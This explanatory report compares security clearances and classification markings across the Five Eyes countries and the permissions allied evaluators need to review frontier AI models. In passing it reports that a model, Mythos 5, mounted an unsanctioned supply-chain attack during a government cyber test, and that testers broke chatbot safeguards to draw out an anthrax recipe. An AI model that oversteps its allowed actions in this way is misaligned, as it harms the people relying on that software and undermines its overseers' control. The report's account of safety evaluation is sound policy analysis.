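# Security clearances and shared AI model review among the United States, the United Kingdom and their Five Eyes partners

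## What do allied governments need to see when they review an AI model?

Governments mark information that needs protection as classified, at levels such as Secret or Top Secret. A security clearance is a government's decision that it may trust a person with classified information up to a stated level. Each government clears its own people, and allied governments that exchange secrets have rules for accepting one another's clearances.

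Since 2023 some of these governments have also tested frontier models, the most capable AI models, often before the developer releases them. The tests can involve government secrets, such as how to build a weapon or break into a network, and company secrets, such as how a model works and where it fails. An ally can therefore refuse access to an evaluator whose own government has cleared her to the highest level, possibly for reasons unrelated to her clearance.

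The Five Eyes are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. British and American code-breakers began to work together during the Second World War, and in 1946 their governments signed the UKUSA Agreement, a secret treaty on signals intelligence (intelligence from intercepted communications). Canada joined in 1948, and Australia and New Zealand joined in 1956. The group's name comes from a marking, "AUS/CAN/NZ/UK/US Eyes Only", that limits a document to officials of the five countries. The partners now share much more than intercepts, but the partnership is between governments, so it gives a British official no right to see what an American company knows about its own product.

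### The bodies that review models

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of £66 million. It tests leading models before and after release for risks that include cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and a model's ability to escape human control. Developers give it access by agreement. The institute has no regulatory power, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and it shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies.

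The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the autumn of 2026, and most of its published work carries that name. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change fits a presidential order that bars agencies, where the law allows, from saying "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

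CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also allowed testing in classified environments and the participation of evaluators from across government, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that the public has never used. Much of the outside expertise comes through TRAINS, a taskforce that CAISI chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its founding members, which include the Department of Energy with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland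 Security and the National Security Agency. CAISI probably leads the unclassified work, while agencies with their own classified information do or share the rest. One model can then have two evaluation records, and an ally may be able to read only one of them.

Allies have also had less public material to read lately. CAISI has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two anonymous former officials also told the reporter that the White House now has CAISI staff report to it informally.

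On 2 June 2026, the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence for the United States, a formal part in reviewing AI models. The order told the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides which models cross the threshold to become "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The measurement is not voluntary, as Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out, and the government will share its assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may be unable to read the findings about its own model.

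Canada and Australia also have institutes. The UK's AI Security Institute announced a partnership with the Canadian one in May 2024, and in May 2026 it agreed with the Australian one to collaborate on evaluation practice and share research findings. That collaboration involves much less than access to an unreleased model. The April 2024 agreement between the British and American institutes covered shared model access and transfers of expert staff.

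New Zealand probably has no institute like UK AISI, though the evidence is thin. The New York Times's list of countries with such institutes includes Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore, but not New Zealand. The list may well be incomplete, because it also omits South Korea, where the international network of these institutes met in the summer of 2026. The partnerships that UK AISI has announced on its blog do not include a New Zealand institute either.

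### What a reviewer examines, and who owns it

Model evidence is whatever a reviewer needs to judge how dangerous a model is and how well its developer has contained it. Reviewers first need access to the model. They can learn something by questioning the public version, but if it refuses to discuss anthrax, they can't tell how much it could help someone who got round the refusal. Developers therefore frequently give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can measure this.

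Testing a model's safeguards is a separate task. In May 2026 a UK AISI team sent one chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe for anthrax, and the same team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. Testers can do this from outside, as any attacker would. If the developer explained how the filters work, testers could look for weak points directly and judge whether a fix will hold.

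Reviewers also need the developer's internal test results, its records of incidents in which a model misbehaved, and information about how it trained the model. It is uncertain how much of this governments receive. UK AISI claims privileged access to companies' "development approaches", while The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers receive no information about how top models are trained and created. Both could be right, since "development approaches" could mean safety practices and exclude training methods. The newspaper's claim is more specific, and training methods are what a developer would least want a rival to learn.

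All of this belongs to the developer, which keeps it confidential through contracts and trade-secret law, as a drug company does with unpublished trial data. No government has classified it, and a reviewer's security clearance does not affect who owns it. The June order reflects this by making the government's access subject to confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure requirements.

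Governments produce the remaining evidence. To find out whether a model can help someone build a weapon, testers need questions about building weapons and reliable answers, which may be as sensitive as the weapon's design. Cyber tests may be similarly sensitive if they draw on an intelligence agency's methods of breaking into networks. The results can also be sensitive because they show which attacks a model makes easier.

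Ownership of the information can also be split between a government and a company. In October 2026 UK AISI published a study of why Mythos 5, a model from the American developer Anthropic, had mounted an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack through software that other people rely on) during one of the institute's cyber tests. The incident record belonged to the British government and the model to Anthropic. A classified report on an unreleased model would likewise be a government secret containing the company's confidential details.

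### Four terms that are easy to confuse

Before a nurse starts work, a hospital checks her references and criminal record and decides whether it can trust her with patients. A security clearance is a similar decision about a person.

The hospital also keeps some drugs on an open shelf and others in a locked cupboard. The lock is like a classification level, which is assigned to the item itself based on the harm it could do in the wrong hands.

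Under the need-to-know rule, a cleared person sees only what her task requires. Similarly, a nurse may open the records of patients on her own ward but not those of a neighbour on another ward, although the hospital trusts her equally in both cases.

Suppose the hospital has agreed to send a patient's file to one clinic abroad, but not to a second clinic whose nurses passed equally strict checks. Releasability works the same way between countries. The government that owns classified information decides whether a given foreign country may see it, and excellent vetting in that country does not oblige the owner to share it.

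### The four permissions

An allied evaluator may need as many as four separate permissions, and a different authority can be responsible for each.

- The government that holds the classified information must recognise her clearance, which her own government granted.
- The government that owns the information must decide to release it to her country.
- The developer must consent to her seeing whatever belongs to it.
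- The government that controls exports of the technology, which for an American model is the US government, must authorise the transfer wherever its rules require a licence.

The last of these comes from export control law, which requires government permission to send certain goods, software or technology to foreign countries or people. It can apply to unclassified material.

| Evidence | Owner | Permissions an allied evaluator needs |
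|---|---|---|
| A model whose developer has published it for download | Developer, but open to all | Usually none |
| Access to an unreleased model | Developer | Developer's consent, plus export authorisation if the model is under control |
| Safeguard details, internal test results, incident records, training information | Developer | Developer's consent, plus export authorisation if the material is under control |
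| A government's classified test questions | The government that wrote them | Recognised clearance and release decision; export rules may also apply |
| Classified results that contain a developer's confidential, export-controlled details | Government and developer | All four |

The top row includes GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Open-weight means that anyone can download the trained model. Both CAISI and UK AISI have assessed GLM-5.2, and neither needed early access from Z.ai or any secret information to do so.

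The developers of the most capable American models do not publish them in this way, and an allied government usually needs only the developer's consent to review one. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, an earlier model in the same line, and held it back from the public because of its hacking ability. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive access, and it released its findings six days after the announcement. The developer's consent is no longer enough if a government adds its own condition, as the US government did that June with an export order on two Anthropic models.

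A review requires all four permissions much less often, but the stakes are highest when it does. For example, an NSA report on an unreleased model might reproduce working attack code and explain how the testers disabled the safeguards. Before a British evaluator could read it, the US government would have to accept her clearance and release the report to the United Kingdom. If the developer had supplied the model under a nondisclosure agreement, it would probably have to consent too, and the technical passages could require an export licence.

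### What clearances the institutes ask of their own staff

Public information on this point is patchy and comes mostly from careers pages and job advertisements. Britain's National Security Vetting system includes the Counter Terrorist Check, Security Check (SC) and Developed Vetting (DV). According to the AI Security Institute's careers page, the level required depends on the post, and some posts need no vetting. The two lower checks usually require at least two years of recent residence in the United Kingdom, and DV usually requires ten. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs. Xander Davies, who leads the team that broke the chatbots' safeguards, is an American.

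Clearance requirements rise with the sensitivity of the subject. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist*, an advertisement for a chemical and biological post, requires applicants to hold DV or be able to obtain it, and states that DV is "largely restricted to UK nationals". Another advertisement, *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, requires SC and asks that applicants be willing to undergo DV.

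CAISI is stricter about nationality and requires all its employees to be US citizens, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*. When NIST advertised for a cyber expert, it required a current TS/SCI clearance, which is a Top Secret clearance with access to intelligence that agencies keep in separate compartments. NIST said the job needed immediate access to classified intelligence. CAISI set the same condition for the biologist who would lead its chemical and biological evaluations. Both posts were open only to people who already had clearance, whereas an applicant for the British post could join first and go through vetting afterwards. NIST listed no clearance requirement for a research scientist who would study AI systems in real-world use.

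Neither careers page gives the number of staff who hold each clearance, so an outsider cannot tell how many of either institute's evaluators could read a classified result. The June order sets no clearance level for the people who run the classified cyber benchmark, although presumably they must all hold a clearance. The Canadian and Australian institutes are subject to their own governments' vetting rules, so British and American practice is a poor guide to practice there.

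Neither the British chemical and biological job advertisement nor the American cyber one mentions an allied country's clearance as a substitute for a domestic one. Those conditions apply to employees, however. A visiting evaluator still works for her own government and keeps the clearance it gave her, so the host government has to decide how far to rely on that clearance.

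## How do clearance levels in the five countries correspond?

Before a host government can rely on a visiting evaluator's clearance, it has to work out the equivalent in its own system. All five countries mark their most sensitive documents TOP SECRET and vet people more closely before letting them read those documents. Below that level, the countries have different numbers of levels, and two clearances with the same name can require different checks.

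### Markings and vetting

Governments compare markings to know how to protect one another's documents, such as which network may carry them, and compare vetting to know whether one another's officials have been checked enough to read them. Two countries whose markings match may still vet the people who read those documents differently.

Australians need a security clearance to read some documents that British suppliers' staff can read without one. Australia marks these documents PROTECTED, one step below SECRET, and requires a clearance called Baseline to access them, according to the Australian Government Security Vetting Agency's *Security Clearance Applicant Guide Book* (2025). The United Kingdom has no equivalent level. Under the Ministry of Defence's *UK-Australia Arrangements for the Handling and Transmission of Defence Classified Information* (2024), British suppliers handle PROTECTED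 documents as UK OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, with some additional protective measures. Their staff need only basic recruitment checks on identity, nationality and employment, plus a criminal record check where national rules require one.

The translation does not work in reverse either, so anyone using a table of equivalents has to know in which direction it runs. Australia's lower marking, OFFICIAL: Sensitive, also becomes OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE in Britain, so two Australian markings share one British equivalent. Australian suppliers who receive a British OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE document treat it as OFFICIAL: Sensitive. The notice covers only defence information. It was still included on 2 December 2026 in the Ministry of Defence's *Industry Security Notice (ISN)* (2010), a running list of such notices.

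Britain and the United States had this trouble in the Second World War too. In September 1941 the British chiefs of staff paired their own Most Secret with the American Secret, their Secret with the American Confidential, and their Confidential with the American Restricted. By June 1942 the Vice Chief of Naval Staff was reporting, in the Chiefs of Staff Committee's *Classification of Secret Documents* (1942), that the practice had harmed security. He cited an American rule that only commissioned officers could receive certain Secret publications, and only for their own duties. The pairing apparently did not account for who could hold the documents.

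### The British levels

The British government's guidance on clearance levels, *National security vetting* (2024), starts with the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS), which is a pre-employment check by the employer and not a clearance. The main clearances above it are the Counter Terrorist Check (CTC), Security Check (SC) and Developed Vetting (DV). SC and DV also have enhanced versions, eSC and eDV, for a limited set of posts.

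| Level | What it opens | Checks | Formal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSS | OFFICIAL; SECRET only exceptionally, under supervision and with written authorisation | Identity, right to work, employment history, unspent convictions | None (not a clearance) |
| CTC | Certain sites, posts close to public figures at risk, material useful to terrorists | BPSS, security questionnaire, employer's records, spent and unspent convictions, Security Service (MI5) records | 10 years |
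| SC | Regular SECRET; occasional supervised TOP SECRET | As for CTC, plus credit and financial history | 10 years |
| eSC | Regular SECRET; occasional controlled TOP SECRET; SECRET codeword material | As for SC, plus financial and internet questionnaires, a full review of finances and a detailed interview | No separate period in the guidance |
| DV | Regular TOP SECRET; a precondition for any TOP SECRET codeword material | As for SC, plus a full review of finances, a detailed interview and interviews with referees | 7 years |
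| eDV | A very small number of posts that need more assurance than DV | As for DV, plus questions on family and travel and an interview with the applicant's supervisor | No separate period in the guidance |

Codeword material is information marked with an extra word beside its classification, which limits access to people the owner has approved for that subject.

CTC is meant to keep terrorists away from people, places and materials, and it does not give access to any classification tier. Someone who holds it has no more right to a SECRET document than a colleague with BPSS alone, so an ally would be mistaken to treat it as a low-level secrecy clearance. The Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications Policy* (2024) does not include CTC in its vetting requirements. It requires BPSS at OFFICIAL, SC for regular or uncontrolled access to SECRET, and DV for the same kind of access to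 TOP SECRET.

The review periods are maximums, and whoever is responsible for the risk in a post can review a clearance earlier. The limits fall to five years for CTC and seven for SC for contractors whose firm has no Facility Security Clearance, the approval that lets a company hold classified material.

The guidance does not require a set number of years of residence or reserve any level for British citizens. Employers add their own rules, such as the AI Security Institute's residence requirements. The listed checks do not include a polygraph, even for eDV. British vetting relies on records, questionnaires and, at the higher levels, an investigating officer's interviews with the applicant and people who know her.

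### The American levels

According to *Security Clearance Frequently Asked Questions* from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, most US agencies have three clearance levels (Confidential, Secret and Top Secret), and the Defense Department issues more than 80% of all clearances. The Energy Department mainly issues two of its own, L and Q.

An American clearance only makes a person eligible for access, and the need-to-know rule still applies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2013).

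| Level | What it opens | Checks | Polygraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential | CONFIDENTIAL | Questionnaire; criminal, credit, employment and security records | Not routine |
| Secret | Up to SECRET | The same investigation as for Confidential | Not routine |
| Top Secret | Up to TOP SECRET | As for Secret, plus an interview with the applicant and interviews with people who know her | Depends on the employer |
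| Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) | Named compartments of intelligence | Usually the Top Secret investigation, then a separate decision on eligibility and a briefing for each compartment | Common in intelligence agencies |
| L | Lower levels of nuclear weapons information, and ordinary information up to SECRET | Comparable to Secret | Not routine |
| Q | Nuclear weapons information up to TOP SECRET, and ordinary information up to TOP SECRET | Comparable to Top Secret | Certain sensitive posts |

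SCI restricts access to certain intelligence, usually because of how an agency collected it. It is added to a clearance, so the American cyber post described earlier asked for "TS/SCI". The CIA and the NSA polygraph their own staff, while a Top Secret holder in an ordinary department may never take a polygraph. Two Americans with the same clearance can therefore have had different tests, and an ally who sees only "Top Secret" on a form cannot tell which tests the holder has taken.

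L and Q clearances exist because American classified information has two legal foundations, which Texas A&M University's *What is Controlled Unclassified Information?* identifies as an executive order on national security information and the Atomic Energy Act. The Act covers nuclear weapons information, which it calls Restricted Data. Despite its name, Restricted Data can be TOP SECRET, whereas New Zealand's RESTRICTED is a low marking that needs no formal vetting. L does not give access to Secret Restricted Data, which requires Q, so L and Secret clearances give overlapping but not identical access.

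American clearances are for citizens, with narrow exceptions. A foreign national with rare expertise can receive a limited authorisation, up to Secret, for a specific purpose. The United States sets no minimum period of residence, but the standard questionnaire asks for ten years of addresses and investigators must be able to check them. Agencies used to reinvestigate Top Secret holders every five years, Secret holders every ten and Confidential holders every fifteen. Continuous vetting, in which computers check criminal, financial and other records throughout a person's employment, has largely replaced these periodic reinvestigations.

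Below the clearances, many American officials have a "public trust" determination, a decision that they are suitable for a responsible job. *Top Secret / Sensitive Compartmented Information (TS/SCI) Clearance*, a handbook page from the US General Services Administration, says that most staff in the agency's technology service hold public trust posts and that those who need classified information must also get a clearance. Public trust is the closest American equivalent to BPSS, though BPSS allows supervised access to SECRET information in exceptional cases.

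### Canada, Australia and New Zealand

Canada changed its rules in January 2025. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Security Screening* (2025) sets three levels, Reliability status, Secret and Top Secret, each with an ordinary and an enhanced version. Reliability status is the minimum for every government position and requires a criminal record check, a credit check and a five-year background check. Because it is a status rather than a clearance, it does not give access to classified information. A Secret clearance adds a ten-year background check and an assessment by the Canadian Security Intelligence Service of the person's loyalty to Canada.

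For Top Secret, the checks extend to the internet, police records, foreign travel, passports, assets and military service. The directive allows either a questionnaire or an interview, although the Department of National Defence's *Modernizing Security Screening in the Government of Canada* (2025) describes interviews as mandatory. Only Canadian citizens may now receive Top Secret. Non-citizens who held it when the directive took effect may keep it while it remains valid, until January 2030 at the latest. Enhanced Top Secret, for sensitive intelligence and defence work, adds a polygraph.

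Canadian Reliability and Secret screening lasts ten years, and Top Secret lasts five. Suppose a British and a Canadian evaluator both passed top-level vetting in March 2020. In December 2026 the British evaluator's DV is still within its seven-year term, but the Canadian's Top Secret clearance was due for renewal in March 2025. If she did not renew it, she cannot fall back on Secret, because an expired Canadian clearance does not turn into a lower one (Department of National Defence, *Is your security clearance up to date?*, 2026). Canada now also runs some checks between renewals, so the longer British interval does not by itself show that one evaluator has had less scrutiny than the other.

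The Australian Government Security Vetting Agency (AGSVA) issues four levels of clearance. Baseline gives access to PROTECTED information, Negative Vetting 1 (NV1) to SECRET and Negative Vetting 2 (NV2) to TOP SECRET. Positive Vetting (PV) adds access to some caveated information, which has an extra restriction on who may see it, according to the Government of South Australia's *Australian Government Security Vetting Agency*. As the names roughly suggest, negative vetting looks for reasons to refuse an applicant, while positive vetting tries to establish that the applicant is trustworthy. AGSVA tells Baseline applicants to supply five years of addresses and NV1 and NV2 applicants to supply ten. Australia normally requires citizenship, but an agency can ask for a waiver.

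Australia is gradually replacing its Positive Vetting clearance with TOP SECRET-Privileged Access, which has been the responsibility of the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation, the domestic security service, since 2023. For some years, an ally may therefore meet two Australians who do similar work but hold different top-level clearances from different agencies.

New Zealand has kept more levels than the others. A wallchart from the New Zealand Government (2023) lists six markings above UNCLASSIFIED: IN-CONFIDENCE and SENSITIVE for policy and privacy, then RESTRICTED, CONFIDENTIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET for national security. Formal vetting begins at CONFIDENTIAL, according to the information security manual of GCSB, the country's signals intelligence agency. The Ministry for Primary Industries' *What is a national security clearance?* lists clearances at Confidential, Secret and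 Top Secret. The ministry reviews clearances after five years and treats them as lapsed when the holder leaves.

New Zealand also has a Top Secret Special clearance. Its security service, NZSIS (2012), said in reply to an information request that this clearance was for staff of intelligence organisations who might have frequent access to the most sensitive material. Candidates usually need a background that investigators can check for 15 years, or back to the age of 18, according to the New Zealand Intelligence Community's *How to apply*.

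New Zealand also has the most open nationality rules of the five. The ministry prefers citizens for Secret and Top Secret, but it will consider someone who has been a citizen or resident of any of the five countries for the last ten years. Even the intelligence agencies accept New Zealand residents who have been citizens of another Five Eyes country for at least ten years. A British evaluator who moved to New Zealand could therefore apply for a clearance there based on her years in Britain. New Zealand would rely on British records that its investigators can check, but it would make its own decision. Recognising an existing British clearance is a separate step, which usually depends on an agreement between the two governments.

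### The nearest equivalents

The table pairs clearances by the information they open, which is usually the first thing a host asks about. It has no legal force.

| United States | United Kingdom | Canada | Australia | New Zealand | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public trust | BPSS | Reliability status | Agency's own pre-employment checks | Authorisation for RESTRICTED and below | These are mostly decisions about suitability for a job. Only BPSS allows exceptional supervised access to SECRET. |
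| Confidential | None; SC is the next step up | None; Secret | None exact; Baseline reaches only PROTECTED | Confidential | The UK and Canada have no clearance that stops here. British suppliers treat PROTECTED as OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE. |
| Secret; L | SC | Secret | NV1 | Secret | SC and NV1 can allow limited access to TOP SECRET. L covers some nuclear information that Secret does not. |
| None exact | eSC | Enhanced Secret | None exact | None exact | eSC is for codeword material and exposed posts. Enhanced Secret is mainly for criminal and law enforcement intelligence. |
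| Top Secret; Q | DV | Top Secret | NV2 | Top Secret | Review periods and citizenship rules differ. Q opens nuclear weapons information that the others do not. |
| Top Secret with SCI access | DV plus admission to the codeword; eDV for a few posts | Top Secret or Enhanced Top Secret, plus admission to the compartment | PV or TOP SECRET-Privileged Access, plus any briefing | Top Secret Special, plus any briefing | Canada polygraphs at Enhanced Top Secret and US intelligence agencies polygraph many staff. The UK lists no polygraph. |

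Clearance levels correspond most reliably at Secret and Top Secret. DV closely resembles the American Top Secret investigation, since both involve an interview, financial checks and conversations with people who know the applicant. CTC has no row in the table because it does not give access to any of the information the table covers. The remaining differences matter most in three situations that a visiting evaluator could easily encounter.

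### An American CONFIDENTIAL report arrives in London

Until 2014 the UK had six markings: UNCLASSIFIED, PROTECT, RESTRICTED, CONFIDENTIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. According to Forces News' *What are the MOD's security classifications?*, the government then cut them to OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET to make documents easier to classify correctly. The civil liberties group Statewatch asked in *Government Security Classifications April 2014* whether CONFIDENTIAL and RESTRICTED documents would now move up to SECRET, given that the country's treaties still used the old levels.

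Suppose an American agency sends the AI Security Institute a report on a model's hacking ability and marks it CONFIDENTIAL. British officials cannot use that marking, so they must choose between OFFICIAL, the tier below, and SECRET, the tier above. Where a security agreement exists, Cabinet Office policy requires them to protect foreign information at least as well as British information of equivalent classification. Because CONFIDENTIAL has no exact British equivalent, SECRET is the safe choice and probably the one they would make. The reader would then need SC. Under OFFICIAL, someone with only BPSS could read a document for which an American needs a clearance.

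The report remains American information at CONFIDENTIAL even though the British handle it at a higher tier. If a British official summarises it under a SECRET marking, the summary is harder to send back, because an American colleague with only a Confidential clearance could read the original but not the summary.

Other countries have closed similar gaps by adopting a partner's standard without its marking. France, for example, did not use a RESTRICTED marking in its national system but protected EU documents at that level at least as strictly as EU rules required, according to a footnote in *Equivalence of Security Classifications*, an EU table on the UK government's legislation website.

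Canada still marks documents CONFIDENTIAL but no longer has a clearance at that level, whereas the United Kingdom no longer uses the marking. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Personnel Security Standard*, which it withdrew in October 2014, had a matching clearance called Level I, but the current directive has none. Anyone who needs CONFIDENTIAL information must get Secret screening, as the Canadian Commercial Corporation's *How do I get security clearances for my employees?* tells exporters. The American Confidential clearance therefore has no Canadian equivalent.

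### An SC holder asks for a TOP SECRET document

SC is for people who need long-term, frequent and uncontrolled access to SECRET. It also allows occasional, supervised access to TOP SECRET. An SC-cleared evaluator at the institute might therefore read a British TOP SECRET annex with a colleague present, then hand it back.

The same evaluator could then visit Washington and ask to see an American TOP SECRET annex on the same terms. Her hosts would find that SC corresponds to a US Secret clearance and refuse, as they ordinarily would for an American with a Secret clearance who had no exceptional authorisation. Her supervised access in London was lawful because a British official allowed it for a British document, and an American host has no reason to assume that this permission extends to American documents.

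Australia has a comparable exception. AGSVA's *Security clearance definitions* says that NV1 permits temporary access to TOP SECRET in certain circumstances. The British exception depends on supervision, while the Australian one is limited in time. A table that listed SC and NV1 as giving access to TOP SECRET would overstate both clearances, and one that listed access only up to SECRET would omit some access that both governments grant.

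The difficulty is mostly practical, and a government can avoid it by choosing the right clearance before it sends someone. An evaluator who will need TOP SECRET material abroad more than once should probably have DV, even if SC is enough for her work at home. UK AISI's strategic awareness post already allows for that.

### A DV holder asks for compartmented intelligence

DV is the usual British match for Top Secret, but it does not by itself give an evaluator access to everything an American colleague with TS/SCI can read. The British guidance requires DV for posts that involve any access to TOP SECRET codeword material. The agency that controls the material must also decide that she needs it, brief her on the rules and record that it has admitted her.

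Canada describes this separation more openly than the other four countries. Its signals intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment, defines who may have access to signals intelligence compartments and keeps a national list of the people it has admitted. The Department of National Defence does the same for Talent-Keyhole, a separate compartment for intelligence from satellites. A Canadian with the highest clearance can still be on neither list.

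A compartment does not always imply a higher classification, either. The British eSC exists partly for posts that need SECRET codeword material, so a person with full TOP SECRET access might be unable to read a SECRET document because they lack access to its codeword. Ranking clearances from low to high does not capture this, because codewords divide information by subject at more than one level.

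For shared model review, the difference could decide who reads the most useful results. A British expert with DV might have gone through a similar investigation to an American colleague with TS/SCI and know as much about the model, but still lack the separate SCI eligibility decision and briefing. She might also never have taken a polygraph, which an American intelligence agency may expect of its own staff. An agency that wants to admit her has to decide whether the British interviews and financial review give it enough confidence without one. Some people doubt that polygraphs detect lies well, so not having taken one may have little bearing on her reliability, but an agency can still point to the difference.

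### Sensitive information below the clearance levels

Much of what a model reviewer handles would probably be classified below CONFIDENTIAL. In Britain it would often be marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE. The Cabinet Office tells officials to add "-SENSITIVE" to OFFICIAL information that they do not intend to publish and that would interest hostile actors, activists or the media. Information with this marking is still in the OFFICIAL tier, so a reader needs only BPSS and a reason to see the document.

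The nearest American category is Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI). A 2010 executive order created it to replace agencies' many different ways of handling sensitive unclassified information, according to the University of Arizona's *CUI FAQs* (2025). An agency may use the marking only when a law, regulation or government-wide policy calls for protection and the information fits a category in an official registry.

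CUI and OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE overlap heavily in practice. A developer's trade secrets would probably be OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE in the British institute's files and CUI in CAISI's, because the CUI registry has a category for proprietary business information. But a British official applies "-SENSITIVE" by judging the harm a leak could do, whereas an American official needs a legal basis to mark information CUI. An embarrassing internal email about a delayed evaluation could therefore be OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE in the United Kingdom but fit no CUI category in the United States.

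No general published rule seems to equate American Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) with the British OFFICIAL marking. Where no security agreement covers a foreign document, British officials must protect it at least to the standard of OFFICIAL, and they may choose something stronger. CUI that reached London this way could get less protection than its American sender expected, unless the sender stated what was needed. An unclassified marking also doesn't necessarily make a document easier for an ally to see. American agencies can label CUI as closed to foreign nationals, and a British evaluator whose Developed Vetting (DV) qualifies her for TOP SECRET would still have to ask for permission to see it.

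## Does a clearance from one country count in another?

No US policy converts a British Top Secret clearance into an equivalent American one, according to Lindy Kyzer, director of content at ClearanceJobs. She was responding to clearance holders in other countries who had asked whether the Five Eyes alliance gave them this right. Her answer seems to conflict with a US government statement. In August 2011 the U.S. Department of State told the British Embassy that people with "appropriate security clearances issued by the United Kingdom Government" may have access to classified American defence articles, including technical data. The access had to follow the two countries' general security agreement of 14 April 1961.

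Both answers are right. Kyzer was writing about conversion, in which the United States would issue a British official an American clearance because she already has a British one. The State Department was writing about clearance recognition, in which one government accepts, for a stated purpose, another's assurance that a person is cleared, without issuing its own clearance. Driving licences work similarly. A British tourist can usually drive in the United States on her British licence, but if she moves there she normally has to get an American one.

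Suppose an evaluator with DV reads an American SECRET report in London. She can do so because the United States has released the report to Britain and accepts British vetting. That acceptance doesn't let her read SECRET reports that the United States hasn't released. It also doesn't give her an American clearance, so she would have none to fall back on if her DV lapsed, and she would start without one if she took a job with an American defence contractor.

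The State Department's letter also accepted BPSS, Britain's pre-employment check, as adequate screening under one provision of the American arms-export rules. Passing BPSS gives a British worker no American status. The department understood at the time that BPSS gave staff access to secret British assets, but BPSS now does so only in exceptional cases. A government that relies on a partner's checks therefore needs to know when they change.

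The letter has limited legal force. The department wrote that cleared British employees "may" receive access, so an American official can still refuse. Neither government intended the exchange of letters to be binding in international law, so any binding duties must come from the 1961 agreement.

### What the 1961 agreement requires

The two governments have since added to the agreement. Its Industrial Security Annex dates from 18 April 1984, and the UK Government cites it in a later cooperation agreement with the United States. On 27 January 2003 the two defence ministries signed a Security Implementing Arrangement, which covers procedures. The United States has a similar set of documents with the Netherlands, where the Dutch Ministry of Defence and U.S. Department of Defense's *Security Implementing Arrangement for Operations* (1990) puts into practice a general agreement from 1960.

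Joint projects can then rely on the 1961 agreement instead of writing their own secrecy rules, as a 2009 memorandum on research into soldiers' equipment does (U.S. Department of State, *Treaties and Other International Acts Series 09-312*, 2009). Such project documents, along with American rules on general security agreements, give a fair picture of the duties involved.

Under such agreements, each government's basic duty is to give the other's classified information "substantially the same degree of protection", according to guidance the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, wrote for the companies it licenses. The wording allows different safes, forms and computer networks, which is useful because the two countries' classification levels do not match exactly.

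Governments can also agree to lower their security requirements. Until April 2003, American contractors had to protect documents marked UK RESTRICTED under the American rules for classified information. The 2003 arrangement ended this, according to the Defense Security Service's *Industrial Security Letter* (2003). After that, contracts set the contractors' duties, and their staff no longer needed a clearance to handle the documents. Contractors could send the documents by first-class mail within the United States in a single envelope. But they still needed Britain's written approval before hiring a subcontractor outside the two countries, and export licensing still applied. Britain no longer uses the RESTRICTED marking, so the two sides must have had to decide how these terms apply to OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE documents.

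The second duty is to respect the sender's limits on use. Software is the closest thing to an AI model in the 2009 memorandum. A government could transfer software only if it judged the transfer necessary or useful to the project and had obtained national authority to release it, and it could restrict the recipient's use of it. Support contractors could not use the information for any purpose outside the memorandum. On the same principle, if an American agency gave UK AISI a classified report to help it test a safeguard, the institute could not assume it was free to use the report to advise a British company.

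Passing information on to a third country requires the sender's permission. This rule, called originator consent, is older than the 1961 agreement. In a 1948 arrangement published in the U.S. Department of State's historical series, the United States and Britain each agreed to seek the other's consent before giving a third country information that the other had produced alone or that they had produced together. Each could still share information that was entirely its own. The arrangement made an exception for classified military information that Britain and Canada exchanged, because Britain had special defence ties with the Commonwealth. It would be unwise for a British official to rely on that exception to send an American report to Canada today, because it predates the 1961 agreement.

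It can be hard to tell who counts as a third country. The 2009 memorandum defined a "third party" to include any person whose government is not one of the two participants. Read literally, this includes a Canadian working for UK AISI. If a future agreement on model testing copied the definition, the institute might have to ask the US government before showing an American document to some of its own staff.

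The reader needs a clearance at the right level from her own government, as the State Department's letter made clear, and a reason to see the information. American contractors' staff face similar conditions under the industrial security rules in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. They must have a favourable eligibility decision, a need to know and a signed nondisclosure agreement. A general security agreement effectively lets the foreign government's decision take the place of the American one.

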